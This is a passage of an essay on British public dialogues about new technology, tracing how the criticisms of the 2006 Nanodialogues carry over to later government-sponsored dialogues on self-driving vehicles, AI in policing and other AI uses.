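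This is a pity, because the experiment bore on what Jones saw as the main weakness of the Demos case. He argued on Soft Machines that technology now affects society mostly through the market. Young people might say they wanted nanotechnology to help the environment and end world poverty, but then support quite different priorities by spending their money on iPods and personal care products. The Demos author accepted the criticism. Focus groups on shampoo and toothpaste could have explored the gap between what people say as citizens and what they buy. They could also have served as market research, since a company has good commercial reasons to find out what worries its customers, whatever it plans to do about its research.

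### Who chose the question

Beth Lawrence emphasised that possibility in an article for Corporate Watch, a British group that investigates companies. She criticised upstream engagement in general, calling it a top-down exercise resembling corporate social responsibility. She argued that academics, officials and industry choose who takes part and what happens to the data, and so exclude some outcomes before the first meeting. Companies can then adapt their marketing to the concerns they have heard. A manufacturer might stop advertising a product's nanotechnology and mention the particles only in the list of ingredients. Lawrence also argued that the appearance of democracy makes people more willing to accept what companies sell them.

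Lawrence gave no example of a company using a dialogue in this way, and the Nanodialogues do not entirely fit her account. She doubted that a facilitated discussion would ever call for compulsory regulation and a moratorium, but the East London panel had called for a version of each. According to NANO2ALL, Corporate Watch's own staff were among the panel's speakers. The official reply supports her account better, since it gave the panel little that the authorities had not already decided to do.

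Her argument about framing is harder to answer. The research councils opened their use of public engagement to discussion, but not their budgets. Unilever's researchers helped write the scenarios. Practical Action chose a problem the two communities really had, but one of the workshop's stated aims was to identify conditions under which nanotechnology might work for them. If the farmers had concluded that the money would be better spent on ordinary wells, the organisers would have struggled to fit that into a project on nanotechnology. NanoJury UK's jurors picked one of their two subjects, but Singh notes that its funders and organisers framed the other.

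The argument for having sponsors is that dialogues without them tend to go unanswered. When Gavelin and colleagues finished their study of six British projects, only the East London inquiry had received a formal reply, which came from its sponsor. The groups discussing the research councils also raised their own questions alongside the sponsor's. But asking a question in a meeting does not put it on the sponsor's agenda. Sciencewise seems to have recognised this, since one of the lessons in Participedia is that participants need new ways to negotiate with their hosts over what a dialogue will cover.

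### Changed people and unchanged institutions

Demos had doubts about public engagement before the first panel met. *The Public Value of Science* warned that it was becoming a busy profession with its own conferences and reports, "never quite impinging on fundamental practices, assumptions and cultures". The paper did not treat public hostility as the problem, since it cited a poll in which 86 per cent of people thought science made a good contribution to society. Demos wanted to change the values and norms by which scientists work. Jones agreed, and pointed out that British universities depended for much of their funding on an assessment that rewarded original papers within a single discipline. A researcher had little to gain from spending time on public dialogue. One of the Nanodialogues scientists later told Gavelin and colleagues that there was "absolutely no kudos" in the work.

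Gavelin and colleagues' report for the Nanotechnology Engagement Group found the clearest benefits among participants. The researchers interviewed eleven members of the public and eight scientists from several of the projects. All but one in each group thought taking part had been worthwhile and would do it again. Five of the scientists had found the public more accepting of science than they expected, and six said taking part had made them reflect on the social side of their work, although three said they already did this. At one meeting in Demos and Lancaster's other project, a woman asked whether she should put a sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and none of the scientists knew. Afterwards, a scientist applied for a grant to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

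That grant application is the sort of change in scientific practice Demos was looking for, but it is a single case. The interviewees had volunteered, and people who disliked the experience may have been less likely to volunteer. The group was not independent either, since its members included Stilgoe, Wilsdon and a representative of EPSRC, though members did not necessarily support the report's recommendations.

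Participants had expected decision-makers to use their conclusions. One from the Nanodialogues would have counted the dialogue a success even if officials had disagreed with the public, as long as they had considered what it said. Some of the civil servants wanted a measure of public opinion or "robust social research", which a few small groups could not provide. Gavelin and colleagues blamed unclear aims and officials' lack of time and training. They argued that a direct effect on policy was too narrow a test, because dialogue more often works indirectly, by changing the outlook of people who later make decisions. This is plausible, but it makes failure very hard to detect. Wilsdon and Willis had promised some influence over the direction of technology, which is much more than making a scientist more thoughtful.

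Gavelin and colleagues also noticed that people in all six projects expressed very similar views, whatever the method. Participants wanted research to serve a social purpose, doubted that government and industry could handle the unexpected, and asked for more openness. Earlier dialogues on GM crops had produced similar concerns. Gavelin and colleagues thought the repetition showed how little institutions had done to seem more trustworthy. It also suggests that most institutions would have learned little more from another round of workshops, however carefully matched to a sponsor, than they could have read already.

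Two of the people behind the Nanodialogues later accepted much of the criticism. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) wrote that advocates like themselves "could be accused of over-promising". They still thought public engagement was necessary for opening up science, but not sufficient. They also wrote that institutions could use it to gain trust for an approach they had already chosen, and that discussion of how to run it had crowded out the question of why to do it. Seven years after the Unilever groups met, engagement still focused overwhelmingly on universities and other public bodies, although most innovation happened in companies.

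Stilgoe and colleagues also thought that the most important benefits of engagement might be those its funders found challenging and inconvenient, and they wanted social scientists to trace effects the funders had never intended. If they are right, a sponsor may be a poor judge of whether the dialogue was any good, even if working through that sponsor is the best way to influence a decision.

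## How far UK public dialogues on AI follow the Nanodialogues

In late 2018 the British government held a public dialogue on self-driving vehicles, which use AI to interpret the road. Jack Stilgoe, who had run the Nanodialogues at Demos, helped to design it. He is the clearest link between the Nanodialogues and public dialogue on AI. No UK dialogue on AI has been found to cite the Nanodialogues directly, so the evidence for their influence is shared people, funding and methods, though some of the later dialogues only resemble them.

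### Money, method and people

Sciencewise, which funded the Nanodialogues, still pays for dialogues on new technology, including AI. In a post titled *Sciencewise*, the programme's director says it will match up to half of a project's funding and supply an adviser (Weeks, 2026). Projects must have a clear link to a policy decision and an identified audience for the results. Demos looked for sponsors in 2005 for much the same reason, and others also wanted to tie dialogues to decisions.

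The method changed more. Helen Pallett, a geographer who spent 2013 observing Sciencewise, writes in *Public experiments* that its early projects were often experimental and tended to lack a clear connection to policy. Some used card games and plays for young people. After a relaunch in 2006, Sciencewise settled on a standard format. In each of several places, a small group that roughly matches the population meets for a day or more. Participants get balanced introductory material and talk to experts and policy-makers. An advisory group checks the process, and a public body is waiting for the results. Pallett and Chilvers, in *STS and democracy co-produced*, count ten of the 13 dialogues active between 2005 and 2010 as close copies of this model. The Nanodialogues, which used a different format for each sponsor, have more in common with the experimental phase.

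Pallett and Chilvers trace the standard format to two other sources. One was the Danish consensus conference, in which a lay panel questions experts and writes a joint report. The other was the mediation between interest groups that the Environment Council, a British organisation, had used in environmental disputes. Demos appears in their history mainly as an advocate, through the pamphlets in which Wilsdon and Stilgoe argued for putting public dialogue at the heart of science policy.

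Phil Macnaghten, who sat on the project's steering group, and Richard Owen, who sat on the Environment Agency's, also connect the Nanodialogues with later debates. In 2013 they and Stilgoe published a framework for responsible innovation, under which researchers and funders should anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, include the public and respond by changing course. Dialogue mainly serves to include the public, and the 2006 experiments had mostly failed to bring about changes of course. The framework gave the experience of the Nanodialogues an indirect route into British research policy, but by then the three could draw on much other work, such as Macnaghten and Chilvers's 2011 review of 17 Sciencewise dialogues.

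Stilgoe's writing on AI continues the Demos argument about who decides what a technology is for. In a paper on self-driving cars, he called the words "self-driving" and "autonomous" misleading because these cars, like other technologies, are shaped by people's assumptions about social needs, solvable problems and economic opportunities. He wanted society to get better at learning about the technology while the machines learned to drive.

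### The dialogue on self-driving vehicles

The Department for Transport and Sciencewise commissioned the 2018 dialogue, and the consultancy Traverse ran it with researchers from University College London. McCool (2019), in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, reports that 158 people in five places completed at least two of the three workshops, which lasted an evening, a full day and a half-day. That is twelve times as many as in East London. Some also rode in a simulator, a slow-moving pod or a highly automated car, and after the ride some thought a fully automated road network was further off than they had assumed.

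In one exercise, each participant picked five considerations, such as affordability or feeling in control, from a list of 33 and used them to judge whether three imagined futures would be better or worse than the present. This gave participants some say over the framing, although the organisers wrote the list and the futures.

The department wanted the results to inform its strategy, its regulations and the technology itself, so much was formally open to influence. The original plan also included a question about the government's role in developing and deploying the vehicles. After talks between the project team and policy stakeholders, the organisers gave this question a lower priority to make time for shared ownership and shared journeys. Participants brought up responsibility and accountability anyway, and the team recorded what they said. The groups discussing the research councils in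 2006 had also raised questions about power that their sponsor had not asked.

The participants wanted to know whether the vehicles would be safe, whether everyone could use them, who would be in control and how the change would happen. They feared that manufacturers would serve the biggest markets instead of the people with the greatest needs, such as disabled people. In an article for Research Professional News, Stilgoe adds that the participants demanded government oversight and wanted competing developers to share information and develop standards. Many thought automation was inevitable and asked only to influence how it came about, which was less than Wilsdon and Willis had hoped for.

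Iain Forbes, the official who chaired the dialogue's oversight group, guaranteed in a foreword that the participants' voices would influence the government's approach. He did not name any specific changes, whereas the East London panel had received a written answer to each of its recommendations. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the department later commissioned Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues to study public perceptions of the Act's safety benchmark. The department kept consulting the public, as Forbes had promised, but the fact that the Act came after the dialogue does not show that the 2018 participants affected it.

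Forbes also wrote that the government could be confident of the technology's full benefits only if it built public trust. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, criticised this way of thinking after taking part in two large dialogues on self-driving vehicles. They described a dominant model in which greater awareness leads people to accept a technology and then adopt it. This model treats people as future users rather than citizens, and assumes that the technology is already well defined. It is close to the old deficit model, but informs people through workshops instead of leaflets. Stilgoe and Cohen still thought that dialogue could change established ideas about both the technology and the public, provided that policy-makers were open to it.

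### Policing and other recent cases

The Home Office, which helps pay for police technology, sponsored a more recent Sciencewise dialogue on AI in policing. Its only documented link with the Nanodialogues is that Sciencewise funded both. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes how 58 people heard from specialists in online and face-to-face workshops. Participants were impressed by AI's speed and its potential to reduce human error and prevent crime, but they expected officers to review its output before making a decision and to deal actively with bias and mistakes. They also worried about data breaches and the loss of human empathy.

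The Home Office was spending a fairly large amount on police AI. Its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence* lists more than £50 million in direct grants for specific projects since the 2024 election, including vans for live facial recognition. A further £115 million was to go on AI and automation, partly for a new national centre. The department also requires police use of AI to be lawful, ethical and transparent, with a robust assessment of the algorithms beforehand. These conditions are consistent with what the participants wanted, though a careful department might well have set them anyway. Because so much money was going into adoption, the public had more chance of influencing how the police used AI than whether they used it.

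The closest counterpart to the Unilever experiment is a citizens' jury on the ethical use of AI in automated decisions. The Royal Society of Arts, a charity, organised it in partnership with the AI company DeepMind. In *The use of public engagement for technological innovation*, d’Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found no formal assessment of the project. From interviews and documents, they concluded that the jurors felt better informed. Interviewees thought the jury had shown other organisations the value of public engagement, but the documents did not confirm this. As with Unilever, DeepMind's willingness to take part is easier to establish than any effect on its work.

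Other organisers have recruited participants differently. For a study of AI and the public good, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body concerned with data and AI, worked with community researchers who knew their areas and could reach people often missing from such research. This answers a criticism of the standard Sciencewise format by a social scientist involved in the programme, who told Pallett and Chilvers that the constant search for disinterested members of the public could be harmful because it shut out people already active on a subject. Better recruitment does not ensure that policy-makers respond, however. In *What do the public think about AI*, a review of public attitudes for the same institute, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) doubted whether policy-makers took up the results of public participation, much as Gavelin and colleagues had in 2007.

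### Why the same requests return

Many of the requests made about AI resemble those the East London panel made about nanoparticles.

| Concern | Nano-remediation, 2006 | Self-driving vehicles, 2018 | AI in policing, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A group of specialists and lay people to oversee the technology | Government oversight, and clarity about who is responsible in an accident | Human review before the police take a decision |
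| Unexpected harm | No use on polluted land until the long-term effects were better known | Assurance that vehicles would be reliable and secure against hacking | Active management of errors and data security |
| Fairness | Attention to residents near test sites | Vehicles that disabled, rural and poorer people could use | Action against unjustified bias |
| Openness | Compulsory publication of test results | Developers sharing information | Not among the main findings |

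The East London panel was the most restrictive, since it wanted to keep the technology out of use for now. Participants in the two AI dialogues mostly set conditions for using AI.

Doubleday and Teubner (2012), in *Public Dialogue Review*, examined this kind of repetition for the UK research councils. Their list of 14 exercises included the Nanodialogues, but they drew their main findings from six later ones, on subjects such as stem cells, energy and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). They identified eight recurring themes:

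1. Support for the research, with conditions attached.
2. A fair distribution of benefits and risks.
3. A role for business in research, but not in setting its agenda.
4. Research that meets clear social needs.
5. A preference for incremental solutions.
6. Scepticism about high-tech answers to complex social and environmental problems.
7. Value for money.
8. Regulation developed alongside the research.

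The dialogues have less in common than the list suggests. A theme qualified if it appeared in at least three of the six dialogues, and Doubleday and Teubner's table of findings shows none of the eight in more than four. They had also grouped similar responses under common headings, which would make the dialogues look more alike.

The repetition could mean that people hold stable values about new technology, or that a standard method produces similar answers. Doubleday and Teubner's explanation combines both. The dialogues all presented research as a way to solve a problem for society, and so invited similar replies. Participants were also reacting to the way Britain governed research, which was much the same whatever the subject. Doubleday and Teubner added that the governance of technologies already in use was notably different. Their account might lead one to expect other concerns to dominate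 discussion of AI products that people already have, but control and fairness came up again in the policing dialogue, which suggests that these concerns do not depend on discussing a technology early.

Some evidence suggests that the method matters too. McCool acknowledged that the materials, specialists and activities influenced what participants thought, and noticed that many views seemed to converge as the self-driving dialogue went on. The team had expected differences between young and old, town and country, and drivers and non-drivers, but found few. The survey taken before the workshops also showed no strong demographic differences, so the discussions cannot have produced all of the agreement. But with 158 participants, the team could easily have missed real differences.

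A much larger survey suggests that people's values are stable. CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, questioned more than 10,000 people between April and June 2025 for its *AI+Policing National Citizen Consultation* (2025). The university reports that 75.5 per cent wanted mandatory accountability processes before the police deployed AI, and fewer than 20 per cent thought there was already enough accountability. About 55 per cent trusted the police to use AI to support decisions, but only 36 per cent trusted AI to make decisions independently. Surveys also frame their questions, but these people had not spent hours with a facilitator and a panel of experts, and most still wanted what the workshop participants wanted. The Harare workshop is also evidence that method does not determine everything, since it combined briefings from scientists with group discussion, as the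 East London workshop did, but its participants raised quite different concerns.

The general wish for oversight and fairness therefore looks fairly stable, and a sponsor will learn little by asking about it again. Doubleday and Teubner advised research councils to start from the eight themes so that a dialogue could get further. Answers about particular uses are harder to predict. Participants in the synthetic biology dialogue were much happier with using engineered organisms in contained energy production than with releasing them into the environment. Those in the self-driving dialogue disagreed about whether passengers should be able to take back control in an emergency. Some found this reassuring, while others pointed out that the passenger might be drunk, unlicensed or reading a book.

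### A technology already in use

Few people had heard of nanotechnology when the Nanodialogues began. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) found that more than half of British adults had used generative AI in the past year. Singh had complained that the NanoJury's discussions of nanotechnology were cut off from everyday life. Familiarity with AI removes that difficulty of upstream engagement, but it can also draw discussion away from the topic. In DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026), which concerned AI trained on sensitive data for research, the organisers found that conversations kept drifting to ChatGPT.

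AI is also used outside familiar products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that uses of AI in public services were largely invisible to the public, although facial recognition in policing was well known. A system can therefore be in daily use before most of the people it affects have formed an opinion of it. In the terms of the Royal Society's 2004 report, public attitudes to such a system are still upstream even though the technology no longer is.

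A second difference is that a few private companies make most of the important decisions about the most capable AI systems. The research councils of 2006 could have changed what they funded. A transport department can regulate vehicles and the Home Office can set conditions for the police, but neither decides what the leading AI companies build. Stilgoe reports that participants in the self-driving dialogue worried about dependence on big technology companies, which their sponsor had limited power to address. The DeepMind jury is a rare case of a leading AI company taking part as a partner.

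AI also changes faster than organisers usually report. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes a dialogue for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The dialogue was part of research that ran from November 2023 to March 2025, but the department did not publish the report until 28 January 2026. By then companies had replaced the AI products of 2023 several times. McCool had warned in 2019 that the self-driving findings were a snapshot and would need refreshing. A permanent body could return to the subject as systems changed. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* describes a proposal for a standing citizens' assembly, which came out of a meeting in March 2026.

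These differences make AI as a whole a poor subject for upstream engagement, but particular uses of a technology, and the rules for them, can still be open to change after it has been developed. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2012 the British fertility regulator and Sciencewise consulted more than 1,000 members of the public on an IVF technique that uses a third person's genetic material to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease. Scientists had already developed the technique, but the law did not yet allow its use. Parliament approved it in 2015. Weeks credits the dialogue with revealing people's ethical concerns so that the regulations could address them. She runs the programme that supported the dialogue, but Pallett and Chilvers also list the decision among the concrete effects of public dialogue.

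Police rules on human review and the safety benchmark for self-driving vehicles offer similar openings for public influence. People can see roughly what the technology does, and a rule is usually easier to change than an industry. This partly eases the Collingridge dilemma, but only where a public body has authority over how the technology is used.

Focusing a dialogue on an undecided detail can also keep a larger question from being discussed. In 2013 Sciencewise supported a government dialogue on fracking that dealt only with how to compensate affected communities. Pallett argues that it helped to narrow the national debate, leaving out public trust, social justice and whether fracking had any place in a low-carbon energy system. A dialogue on how officers should check a facial recognition match could narrow debate in the same way if nobody asked whether the police should be scanning crowds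 at all.
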